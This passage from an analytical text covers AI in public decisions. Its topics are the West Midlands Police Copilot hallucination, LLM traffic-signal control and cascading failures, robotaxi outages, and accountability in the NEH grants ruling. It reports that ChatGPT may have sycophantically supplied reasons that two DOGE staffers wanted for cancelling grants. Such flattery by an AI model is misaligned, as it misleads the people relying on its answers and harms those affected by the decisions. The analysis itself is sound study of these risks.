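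It later emerged that a written report from West Midlands Police to the group had cited a match that never took place, between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on November 9, 2023. Someone at the force traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary.

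The dates don't support the many accounts that treat this invention as the cause of the ban. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, for instance, places the error "behind" the decision. In the table, the gold commander is the officer in charge of overall strategy, and the silver commander is in charge of the tactical plan.

| Date (2025) | What happened | False or AI-sourced claims on record |
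|---|---|---|
| September 5 | The force's intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the results to the silver commander | The invented match |
| September 17 | The manager briefs the first meeting held by the gold commander | The invented match |
| October 7 | The silver commander briefs the council's group orally | Nothing materially wrong, apart from another officer's claim about burned flags |
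| October 10 | The gold commander writes to the group's chair | Claims about disorder in Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| October 16 | Police brief the group orally, and it advises the ban | No invented match, and no repeat of the letter's errors |
| October 24 | The group meets again and considers a written police report | The invented match and further false claims about Amsterdam, some from AI |

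The September entries come from Guildford (2026), a letter to Parliament from Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable. They show that the invented match was in the police's plans for weeks before the ban, but no record shows it reaching the council's group until eight days after the group gave its advice.

AI may still have contributed to the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that the letter of October 10 contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. Maccabi fans had been involved in serious disorder there in November 2024, when their team played Ajax. According to the committee, the police first planned for away fans to attend, and their assessment of the events in Amsterdam was the "tipping point". The group's chair had the claims six days before the ban. Cooke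 points out that the officers who recommended the ban also had the claims in mind, though they didn't repeat them on October 16.

The police also had other reasons. They had reliable intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, they expected large protests, and they wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. The committee could not rule out political influence, because the group included councillors who had campaigned against the match. The group might well have given the same advice without the AI search, and nobody can now measure how much the AI-sourced claims affected it.

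The IOPC, which investigates police conduct in England and Wales, wrote in August 2026 that the October 24 briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". The briefing came after the original advice, so it could only have influenced the choice to leave the ban in place. The group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration" on October 24 and said the group would rely on the report, so the invented match may have added a little support for keeping the ban.

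### How the claims grew

The police report of October 24 is a good example of amplification, much of it by people. The October 10 letter said that the Netherlands had deployed 2,000 officers, which matched the force's record of what Dutch commanders had told it. The later report said 5,000. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they understood the 5,000 figure to relate to a different match, in Paris. Guildford later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption".

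The letter also said that "people were thrown into the river". Two weeks later, the report described Maccabi fans "throwing innocent members of the public into the river". According to the Dutch police, the only person who went into the water was a Maccabi supporter, and members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown him in. The report also described serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers, but official Dutch reports mentioned an assault on one driver and damage to other vehicles. The report said several police officers were injured, but the Dutch police knew of only one, who had lost some hearing.

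Cooke found evidence that some of the fans had targeted Muslims and pro-Palestinian people, and that there had been several incidents involving Palestinian flags. But all seven of the errors about Amsterdam that he listed made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse than the evidence supported. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors that understated the problem. Cooke and the parliamentary committee both concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits what one already believes. Neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation.

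Confirmation bias explains the invented match less well, because a false date for an old fixture doesn't make anybody look dangerous. The error probably survived because it seemed too ordinary to question, although anyone could have checked it against a list of West Ham's results in a minute. Over nearly seven weeks it passed from a search result to an email, a tactical plan, a briefing and a formal report. Each new document made it look more official and gave readers less reason to doubt its source.

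This error passed through many steps but hardly any checks, so its *d* in the formula was close to zero. The force had a unit that checked intelligence, but some of the material in the October 24 report never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke's findings here are preliminary. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's full report, published that September, gave the same account of the Copilot search.

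The council's group tried to check the recommendation. On October 9 its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, because some people had challenged the proposal to exclude away fans. The police replied with the letter of October 10. After the ban drew public criticism, the chair asked for the evidence in writing and got the report of October 24. Both requests went to the police, who had made the recommendation, and both replies added false claims. The Home Affairs Committee argued that the group should have appraised the evidence itself, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. An official Dutch report could have corrected most of the mistakes.

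The police told the council's group that they had consulted the local Jewish community before the ban. They had not, though they had consulted a national Jewish security charity. The committee thought the police had therefore missed a different view of the Maccabi fans. Local residents wouldn't necessarily have known about a match in 2023, but they might have questioned the account of events in Amsterdam.

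### The denials to Parliament

False information about where the match came from then spread in much the same way. On November 28, 2025, after *The Sunday Times* had questioned the evidence, West Midlands Police (2025) told the policing minister in a letter that it was committed to basing decisions on "robust and credible information". Guildford, who signed the letter, said he was satisfied with his officer's account of a meeting with the Dutch police on October 1. Nobody could check that account properly because the officer had typed up his handwritten notes eight days after the meeting and then thrown the originals away.

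On December 1, Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the invented match came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On January 6, 2026, he said that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. According to his letter, he learned of Copilot's role on January 9. He wrote to correct his evidence three days later.

The committee accepted that Guildford hadn't meant to mislead it. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not at first told him or his assistant chief constable about it. But others in the force knew by January 6. The committee had asked Guildford specifically about AI five weeks before that date, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He has since retired.

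Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner, was responsible for holding the force to account, but he did little better at first. He had reviewed the force's own information on Amsterdam and raised no concerns about it in November. On December 1 he told the committee that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, though he was still making inquiries. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report that contradicted the intelligence. He was a second checker in the formula's sense, but he relied so heavily on the first checker's word that his check added little.

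The force has blocked all access to Copilot, according to LBC. The IOPC is investigating Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff, who allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Police Professional reports that the inspectorate wants members of safety advisory groups to declare when they have used AI, and a person to verify all AI-generated material. A declaration in September 2025 might well have prompted someone to look up the West Ham match, but it would not have helped with the figure of 5,000 officers, which seems to have come from a person confusing Amsterdam with Paris.

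## Failures that spread through traffic, power and water systems

An agent that controls traffic signals or water pumps can affect a whole district within minutes, and the damage can then spread through the equipment without anyone repeating the error. By contrast, a wrong number in a staff report spreads only if people read and use it, and they often have days or weeks to correct it.

### Cascades, common causes and feedback loops

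In a cascade, a failure in one part of a system causes failures in other parts. Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* gives the example of an electricity substation that supplies both homes and the pumping stations that send them water. If the substation fails, the homes lose power and may lose water too, even though nothing is wrong with the pumps. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* adds that each failure weakens the system and makes the next one more likely.

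In a common-cause failure, several parts of a system fail because of the same event. One storm can bring down power lines and flood a pumping station. If traffic signals use the same LLM, a faulty update to it could disrupt all of them.

In a harmful feedback loop, the response to a problem makes the problem worse. Suppose a water main bursts and the pressure drops. A program designed to maintain pressure runs the pumps harder, which pushes more water out of the break. The pressure drops again, and the program speeds up the pumps further.

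A city needs different safeguards for each kind of failure. A backup generator at the pumping station would stop the cascade, but it wouldn't help if the storm flooded the generator too. For the burst main, the software needs a limit, such as a rule that stops the pumps from speeding up when flow rises while pressure falls.

Engineers don't all use these terms the same way. A scheme by the researcher Peerenboom, described in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), also includes escalating failures, in which one disruption worsens another that began independently. For example, broken traffic signals could delay a repair crew on its way to a burst water main. Power engineers often use "cascade" more narrowly, for a chain of failures within the grid.

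An AI agent can add ways for a failure to spread. Lewis and Petit distinguish physical dependencies, such as a pump's need for electricity, from cyber dependencies, which involve information. If an agent runs a pumping station that once needed only electricity, the station may also need a data link and a working model.

### How an LLM chooses a green light

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLight*, put an LLM directly in charge of simulated traffic signals. The model chooses between phases, which are groups of movements that can have a green light together without crossing each other's path. A typical simulated junction has four: north–south through traffic, north–south left turns, and the same two for east–west. The process repeats every time the signal is due to change:

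1. The software counts the vehicles on each lane entering the junction. It separates queued vehicles from approaching ones and records roughly how far away the approaching ones are.
2. It turns the counts into text, for example "east–west through lanes: 18 queued, 13 approaching". It adds a description of the junction, the list of phases, and advice to prioritise long queues over distant vehicles.
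3. The LLM writes out its reasoning and names a phase.
4. Ordinary software reads the name of the phase and switches the lights.

Lai and colleagues trained a smaller model to control traffic junctions. They had GPT-4 control simulated junctions, kept the examples in which a separate reinforcement-learning program rated GPT-4's choice best, and trained the smaller model to imitate them. They then trained it further to favour choices that the program rated higher.

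LLMLight treats each junction separately, which can cause congestion at neighbouring junctions. *CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that gives the green light to its longest queue, which runs east–west, while heavy traffic arriving from the north backs up and blocks the street behind it. The paper's system also gives the model the queues, waiting times and recent signals at neighbouring junctions.

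Analysing all this takes time, so CoLLMLight splits the work between two processes. The slower one analyses the neighbourhood and stores recommendations, and the faster one picks the phase from the latest counts and the most recent recommendations. The faster process took about 1.0 second for one junction and 2.5 seconds when the computer handled ten at once, compared with 3.6 and 5.1 seconds for LLMLight. Yuan and colleagues compare these delays with a yellow light, which lasts three to five seconds.

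The need for fast decisions also limits the choice of model. According to *DGLight* (2026), which adapts a model with 8 billion parameters, real-time control usually requires small models or ones that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A city therefore can't assume that its signals would benefit from the abilities of the strongest LLMs. Another successor, *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025), describes a system that sets the length of each green light to the second, but leaves real-world use to future work.

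*ProcessLight* (2026) identifies a weakness in how developers have trained AI traffic-signal controllers. Rewarding only the final choice can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to lead to a good one. For example, a model might misread a queue of 3 cars as 13 and still pick the right signal phase. An engineer overseeing the system may then read the model's explanation and mistake a lucky choice for a sound one. ProcessLight instead breaks each decision into steps and checks them against traffic data.

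### Results in simulation and on real streets

Yuan and colleagues tested their system in one-hour simulations based on real traffic. The table gives the average travel time in seconds. MaxPressure is a conventional rule that compares the queues before and after a junction.

| Method | New York, 196 junctions | Jinan, 12 junctions | Hangzhou, 16 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 1,535.6 | 441.2 | 616.0 |
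| MaxPressure | 1,223.3 | 273.2 | 325.3 |
| LLMLight | 1,187.4 | 268.6 | 312.0 |
| CoLLMLight | 1,000.4 | 267.9 | 308.5 |

CoLLMLight cut travel times by 18% compared with MaxPressure in New York, but by only 2% in Jinan and 5% in Hangzhou. A small city might therefore get most of the benefit from a simple rule like MaxPressure, which engineers can inspect. Training also mattered. When an ordinary Llama model with no traffic training ran LLMLight's process in New York, vehicles waited an average of 549 seconds, compared with 290 under fixed signal timing.

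CoLLMLight's performance fell only slightly when information was late or missing. In two New York simulations, travel times rose by 1.7% and 2.6% when its neighbourhood advice arrived one step late half the time, and by 2.8% and 2.7% when data from a neighbouring junction failed to arrive half the time. Neither test gave the model false information, which is more dangerous because the software has no obvious reason to ignore it.

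At least one LLM has set traffic-light timings on real streets. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of an LLM with about 3 billion parameters at ten connected junctions in the commercial centre of a large, unnamed Chinese city. More than 55,000 drivers pass through each day. A separate program forecasts the next day's traffic from 30 days of data, the LLM drafts a timing plan, and experts at the traffic authority approve it before it takes effect. The LLM makes immediate changes only during incidents, under expert supervision. In the terms used earlier, most of this is deciding subject to approval.

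The researchers compared Traffic-R1 with manual control, alternating the two each week for six weeks and measuring the weekday evening peak. The average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 vehicles (9.3%), the maximum queue fell by 4.4%, and daily staff time fell from over two hours to about half an hour. The paper's summary gives more conservative figures, with average queues reduced by more than 5% and the workload halved.

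Alternating the methods weekly is a sensible design, but each method got only three weeks, and the paper gives no margin of error. The test also can't separate the LLM's contribution from that of the forecasting program. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that limited access and scale kept them from analyzing in detail the instability caused by hallucinations, which is the information a city would most need before removing the experts' approval.

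### A queue that fills the block

A modest timing error can block a second junction within minutes. Suppose that one approach to a junction receives 900 vehicles an hour and can discharge 1,800 an hour while its light is green. Its capacity is 1,800 multiplied by its share of green time. At 55%, the capacity is 990 vehicles an hour, which is enough. Now suppose that low sun makes a camera undercount the cars, and an LLM controller cuts the share to 40%. Capacity falls to 720, so the queue grows by

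900 − 720 = 180 vehicles an hour, or 3 a minute.

If the block behind the junction has room for 30 vehicles, it fills in ten minutes. In practice it would fill somewhat sooner, because cars waiting through a normal red light also take up space.

Once the block is full, the junction upstream can send only 720 vehicles an hour into it, even with a green light. If all 900 arrive there on the same street, a queue grows at that junction too, again by three vehicles a minute. The error becomes a cascade as drivers who meant to turn off before the faulty signal get stuck in the queue, and those who enter the upstream junction without room to leave it block the cross street.

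A queue that backs up from one junction to another can also start a feedback loop. LLMLight describes only the lanes that enter a junction, and its prompt favours those with long queues. At the upstream junction, the model may therefore give more green time to cars that can't move because the road ahead is full, and take it from a cross street where traffic could still move. CoLLMLight provides information about the next junction, which should make this less likely.

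The queue takes longer to clear than to form. If an engineer restores the 55% share after ten minutes, the 30 waiting vehicles take twenty minutes to clear, because the approach can discharge only 90 more vehicles an hour than arrive. A small error can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether it leaves the share above or below 50%. The approach still keeps up with the traffic at 51%, but at 49% the queue grows by 18 vehicles an hour and takes 100 minutes to fill the block, by which time the rush hour may be over.

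### When the same model runs every junction

Every junction in CoLLMLight follows the same trained policy. Suppose a city has 20 junctions, each with a 1% chance of bad signal timing on any evening. If the faults are independent, one junction fails every five evenings on average, and five or more fail on the same evening only about once in 700,000 evenings. If the fault is in the shared model and affects either all the junctions or none, the average is the same, but all 20 fail together on one evening in a hundred.

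Twenty signal failures at once do more harm than twenty on separate evenings, because drivers can't detour around the problem and engineers can't hold traffic back at neighbouring junctions that are already full. The fault may also be harder to notice, because engineers could mistake twenty jammed streets for a busy evening, while one jammed street among clear ones would suggest a bad signal.

If a city's traffic junctions share one AI model, many faults, such as a dirty camera, would still affect only one junction. A bad update, a mistake in the shared prompt, or an unusual event that the model handles badly, such as a snowstorm, is more worrying because it could affect them all. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every junction. A city can keep that advantage and reduce the risk by installing each update at a few junctions first.

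A shared computer can also cause failures in many places at once. Traffic-R1 runs on one central server, but a crash there needn't stop the signals, because staff have already approved the day's plan. A system that relies on the model for a new phase every half-minute would need a backup that took over immediately.

The same concern would apply to a city that used one vendor's model for traffic signals, pumps and power. Han and colleagues describe research on reinforcement-learning programs that control thermal power units and set valves to contain contaminated water. Those programs aren't LLMs, but they show that researchers already consider such equipment suitable for automated control.

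### Outages in San Francisco and Wuhan

Two robotaxi incidents, in San Francisco and Wuhan, show how automated systems can fail together on city streets. Neither the company in San Francisco nor the police in Wuhan blamed an LLM, so the incidents are only analogies for failures of AI agents.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the street. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited so long for an answer that they added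 to the congestion.

The failure cascaded from the power grid to the signals and then to the cars. The confirmation process was also a common cause, since the whole fleet relied on it. That process had worked in smaller outages, so testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo, which has an interest in the explanation, blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage. However, the loss of signals on major routes would have caused serious delays anyway.

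There were also signs of a feedback loop. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car could require moving another first. It argued that this is hard to do if the system treats each car as independent.

More than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026. AP reported that police attributed this to a "system malfunction" without elaborating. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, which stranded some passengers on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries. A safety stop that is reasonable for one faulty car on a quiet street is much less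 safe when a hundred cars make it in moving traffic.

There is no well-known case of an LLM causing a failure that spread through a city's traffic, power or water systems. This is only weak reassurance, because LLMs still control very little of the equipment in these systems, and a short official statement like the one in Wuhan wouldn't reveal what kind of software had failed.

### Hardware, fallback timings and people

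Signal cabinets in the United States usually contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that checks which lamps are on. If crossing streams of traffic get green lights together, it switches the junction to flashing signals, regardless of what the software commands. LLM controllers also provide some protection, because they choose from a list of phases that don't conflict. Even an LLM that makes serious errors is therefore unlikely to cause a collision by giving crossing streams green lights together.

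But a conflict monitor would do nothing about the queue in the example, because giving an approach 40% of the green time is legal. A monitor that switches signals to flashing to prevent a crash may also cause a traffic jam, because flashing signals handle fewer vehicles than working ones.

With fixed-time fallback, each junction stores a timing plan and returns to it when the controller fails. This is practical because fixed timing is still the most common method of signal control, according to *Chat2SPaT* (2025), mainly because of cost and reliability. It works well when a server crashes or a connection drops, since the junction can easily detect both. But if the controller sends a bad but plausible timing, the junction detects no fault and may never switch to the stored plan.

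Falling back to fixed timing can also slow traffic. In the New York simulation, trips under fixed timing took about 54% longer than under CoLLMLight. Engineers could probably narrow that gap by tuning the fixed plan, but if traffic has grown to fill the extra capacity, the switch could start queues. Chat2SPaT proposes that engineers manage their stored plans by chatting with an LLM. If they don't check the result, the fallback could also contain an LLM's error.

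A city could add a limit on queue length. In the example, a rule that restored the old timing once 20 vehicles were waiting would take effect after about seven minutes, before the queue reached the upstream junction. The rule would need a separate sensor, because the camera that undercounted the cars would probably undercount the queue too.

People can take over when all else fails, as police did at junctions in San Francisco. Unlike a stored plan, they can wave an ambulance through or notice that a street is blocked. But they take time to arrive, and few cities could staff 196 junctions at once.

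*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) calls direct LLM control of traffic signals problematic because signals are safety-critical and decisions are urgent. In its design, a conventional controller can propose actions, the LLM interprets forecasts and recommends adjustments, and a filter blocks unsafe actions. This seems better than direct LLM control for most cities, provided that the filter checks for growing queues as well as conflicting green lights.

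### Official guidance on operational technology

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers dams, wastewater treatment and vehicle traffic. It warns that LLMs can give operators false information, and concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It also lists a higher risk of cascading failure as a possible effect of unreliable AI, because AI can link actions more tightly.

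The guidance describes LLMs as typically working on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the control system, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. It recommends sending data out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the control network. An LLM could draft a water utility's maintenance schedule under this arrangement, but it could not open valves.

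Signal timing is harder to classify because the choice between north–south and east–west traffic is ordinarily mainly about delay, but can affect someone's safety after a car has hit a pedestrian. Zou and colleagues tested models on 200 incident descriptions drawn from traffic authorities' records. Traffic-R1 matched the traffic managers' response 85% of the time, compared with 93% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for random choice. Not every mismatch would be dangerous, since some incidents have more than one acceptable response. Still, an 85% match is too low for a model to act alone in emergencies, and the guidance gives a good reason to require an expert's approval.

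CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices. But a person can't realistically approve every choice. In CoLLMLight's simulations, each junction needs a new signal choice every 35 seconds, which comes to about 20,000 choices an hour across 196 junctions. A person can instead approve a daily plan, as in the Chinese trial, or set limits and respond to alarms.

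The guidance also calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and for performance thresholds that trigger the switch. It warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand, which would make manual control a weaker safeguard. Operators should therefore keep practising those skills, and check AI outputs against other sensors or their own observations.

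All of this advice is voluntary, so a city that wants a vendor to follow it has to put the terms in the contract. CISA suggests several terms, including that the vendor disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice and that the operator be able to switch AI features off.

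## Who answers for a decision an agent shaped

A contract can require a vendor to disclose faults in its software, but a resident whose permit was wrongly refused will want an explanation from the city. Accountability concerns whether anyone has to give that explanation and what happens if it is a bad one.

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a city, the actor might be the planning director and the forum might be the council, a court or an auditor. A director who publishes every report but never has to answer questions is open but not accountable in this sense. Accountability also fails when the explanation is false, as when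 West Midlands Police wrongly told Parliament that it did not use AI.

People often use "responsible" to mean accountable, but they also use it to mean at least three other things. Suppose the council approves the corner-lot building based on a wrong apartment count, and the sewer later overflows in a storm. The agent's miscalculation, the planner's copying and the storm are all causally responsible, because each helped cause the overflow. Blame requires fault, so the storm can't be blamed, but a planner who had the correct lot area on screen and didn't look may deserve some blame. Legal liability is a duty to pay or put things right, and an insurer that did nothing wrong may end up paying. The planning director is accountable to the council, even if she was on holiday when the report went out.

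An agent can contribute to a decision and generate text that reads like an explanation. But it can't lose its job or pay damages, so it can't be the actor in Bovens's definition of accountability. Switching off a faulty agent protects future applicants, but it doesn't hold anyone accountable for the agent's earlier decisions.

### Many hands and the nearest person

It was hard to assign responsibility for public decisions long before AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In the corner-lot case, the planner wrote the report, a colleague supplied the traffic count, the commission recommended approval and the council voted.

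Thompson preferred to ask of each official whether they contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out. He rejected giving all the responsibility to the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the error, or to the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual off. He also thought that advisers could share responsibility for a decision that someone else formally made, which matters for a planner who passes on an agent's recommendation.

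Using an agent involves more parties in a decision, including the company that trained the model, the vendor that built a permit tool on it and the city office that bought the tool. Most of them never see the decision, so the blame may go to whoever is closest to it.

In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the operator protects the system and its makers from blame. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Many accounts stressed pilot error, but Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with less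 practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them when they most needed that skill.

A permit clerk who confirms an agent's refusals could easily be in this position. But the nearest person is sometimes the right one to blame. Kingsland's city manager chose to use ChatGPT, wrote the prompts and decided what to tell the council, so he had far more control than the term "crumple zone" implies. To tell these cases apart, a council can ask what the person could have changed and who set those limits.

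### The responsibility gap

Many hands make it hard to find the responsible person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is that with machines that learn, there may be no such person. Applied to a city's agent, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had control over whether it happened.
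2. An official who uses the agent can neither foresee nor control a particular output.
3. The vendor can't either, because the output depends on a training process that nobody fully understands and on a request the vendor never sees.
4. Nobody else is better placed than the official and the vendor.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm that the output causes.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but whether they are true depends on what someone has to foresee to be responsible. Requiring them to foresee the exact output is too strict, since a city that sends out a bus with worn brakes is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even though it couldn't foresee which one. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, officials can often do so, because LLMs are known for false citations, outdated rules and omissions. New York's mayor already knew that the MyCity chatbot gave bad advice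 when the city kept it online after the March 2024 investigation, so the city could hardly claim to be surprised by the next wrong answer. The premise that nobody could foresee the harm is more plausible for a new kind of failure, and an official who adopted a chatbot in early 2023 had a better excuse than one who does so now.

An official can't control each word an agent produces, but does decide whether to use it, what to ask, how much to check and whether to sign. We hold drunk drivers responsible for a crash because they chose to drive, even though they had little control at the moment it happened. Choosing to deploy an agent can likewise make an official responsible for the resulting decision, even if the official had little control over the agent's output.

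A person can be held responsible for the choice to use an agent only if they actually made it. If a department requires everyone to use the agent, a junior planner didn't make that choice, but the head of department did. It is harder to find anyone who chose when the city bought a drafting tool two years ago and the vendor has since added the ability to send emails. A critic can say at most that someone at the city should have been watching for such changes.

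Vendors, too, have more control than the argument implies. They choose the training data, run the tests, decide when to release a model and write the advertisements. The seller of a general chatbot may not foresee its use in zoning, but the seller of a permit checker can foresee wrong answers about permits.

Another reply is that some responsibility does not depend on foresight or control. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "role responsibility" for responsibility that comes with a post, such as a sea captain's for the safety of the ship. A planning director has role responsibility for the department's reports, whether a planner, a consultant or an agent drafted them. If a report is wrong, she must explain the error to the council and correct it, even if nobody could have predicted it.

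Matthias could accept this and still object, correctly, that having to explain a harm isn't the same as being to blame for it. If a city tests an agent properly, gives its reviewers enough time and still issues a harmful decision because of a fault that nobody could have known about, there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher John Danaher calls a related problem the "retribution gap", since people may still want someone to punish. But harm without blame also happens without AI, for instance when a careful engineer relies on a national standard that turns out to be wrong. The city can still explain what happened and compensate the people it harmed. The remaining gap is therefore one of blame, and it is much smaller than the argument suggests.

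Role responsibility can also be unfair. If a mayor imposes an agent on the planning director and forbids her to switch it off, making her answer for its errors only shifts the blame to a more senior person who also lacks control over it. Holding her responsible is fair only if her post includes the power to refuse the tool.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that accountability can fail even when a machine is completely predictable. From 2015 the national government used an automated process to look for welfare overpayments. The process divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$500 a fortnight all year, including while on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove they had not been overpaid.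 It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

No LLM was involved, and anyone could have foreseen the error with simple arithmetic. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. The government did not concede this until November 2019, and a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel testimony, did not report until 2023. Officials and ministers could foresee the error and had control, but for years no forum made them explain their decisions.

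### The ruling on humanities grants

A US court has since had to decide whether a government can pass responsibility to a chatbot, though the case involved a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), rather than a city. On May 7, 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the government had unlawfully terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, museums, archives and other organisations.

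Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to make these grants. The chair normally acts after outside experts, staff and an advisory council have reviewed each application. In March 2025, two staffers, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived from DOGE, an office President Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties and had no experience in government or running grants. NEH staff had already rated the agency's recent grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox searched for more DEI-related grants among those that staff had marked "N/A".

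Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

When asked whether projects related to diversity "at all", ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, and the preservation of old Boston Pops recordings. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them, which would be sycophancy. But the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any project about people or culture relates to diversity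 in some way.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. On April 1 he asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated reasons showed no connection to DEI, but acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an account outside the agency. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

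McDonald could tell that some of the reasons were bad, which met part of the test for whether an official has really made a decision, but he lacked the authority to change the result. He later testified that he had been the final decider, but he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't. McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf". It still drew attention to the wrong person, since the letters told recipients to contact McDonald with urgent questions. Even after the ruling, Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that McDonald had sent the letters.

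The government argued that if anything had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. McMahon found no evidence of meaningful review. She also found that the government had ended 1,057 grants solely because the combined process had marked them as related to DEI.

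This is close to the argument from the choice to deploy. Fox probably didn't foresee that ChatGPT would flag the Boston Pops, and on Matthias's premises that might have excused him. But he had set up a process that acted on whatever it answered. McMahon was deciding whether the government had broken the law, not whether Fox was morally to blame, so her ruling doesn't refute Matthias. But it shows that a court can hold a government responsible for an output that none of its staff predicted.

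A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar defence from a company in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

### What the ruling leaves open

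McMahon decided the NEH case on three grounds. The government had violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the views it associated with them or their link to the Biden administration. It had violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics as criteria. DOGE also had no legal authority to end NEH grants.

None of these grounds depends on AI, so the government would presumably have lost even if Fox had sorted the grants by hand. McMahon declined to exercise jurisdiction over claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. She therefore did not rule on whether a twenty-word chatbot answer can ever be an adequate reason for a public decision, a question most cities would probably like answered.

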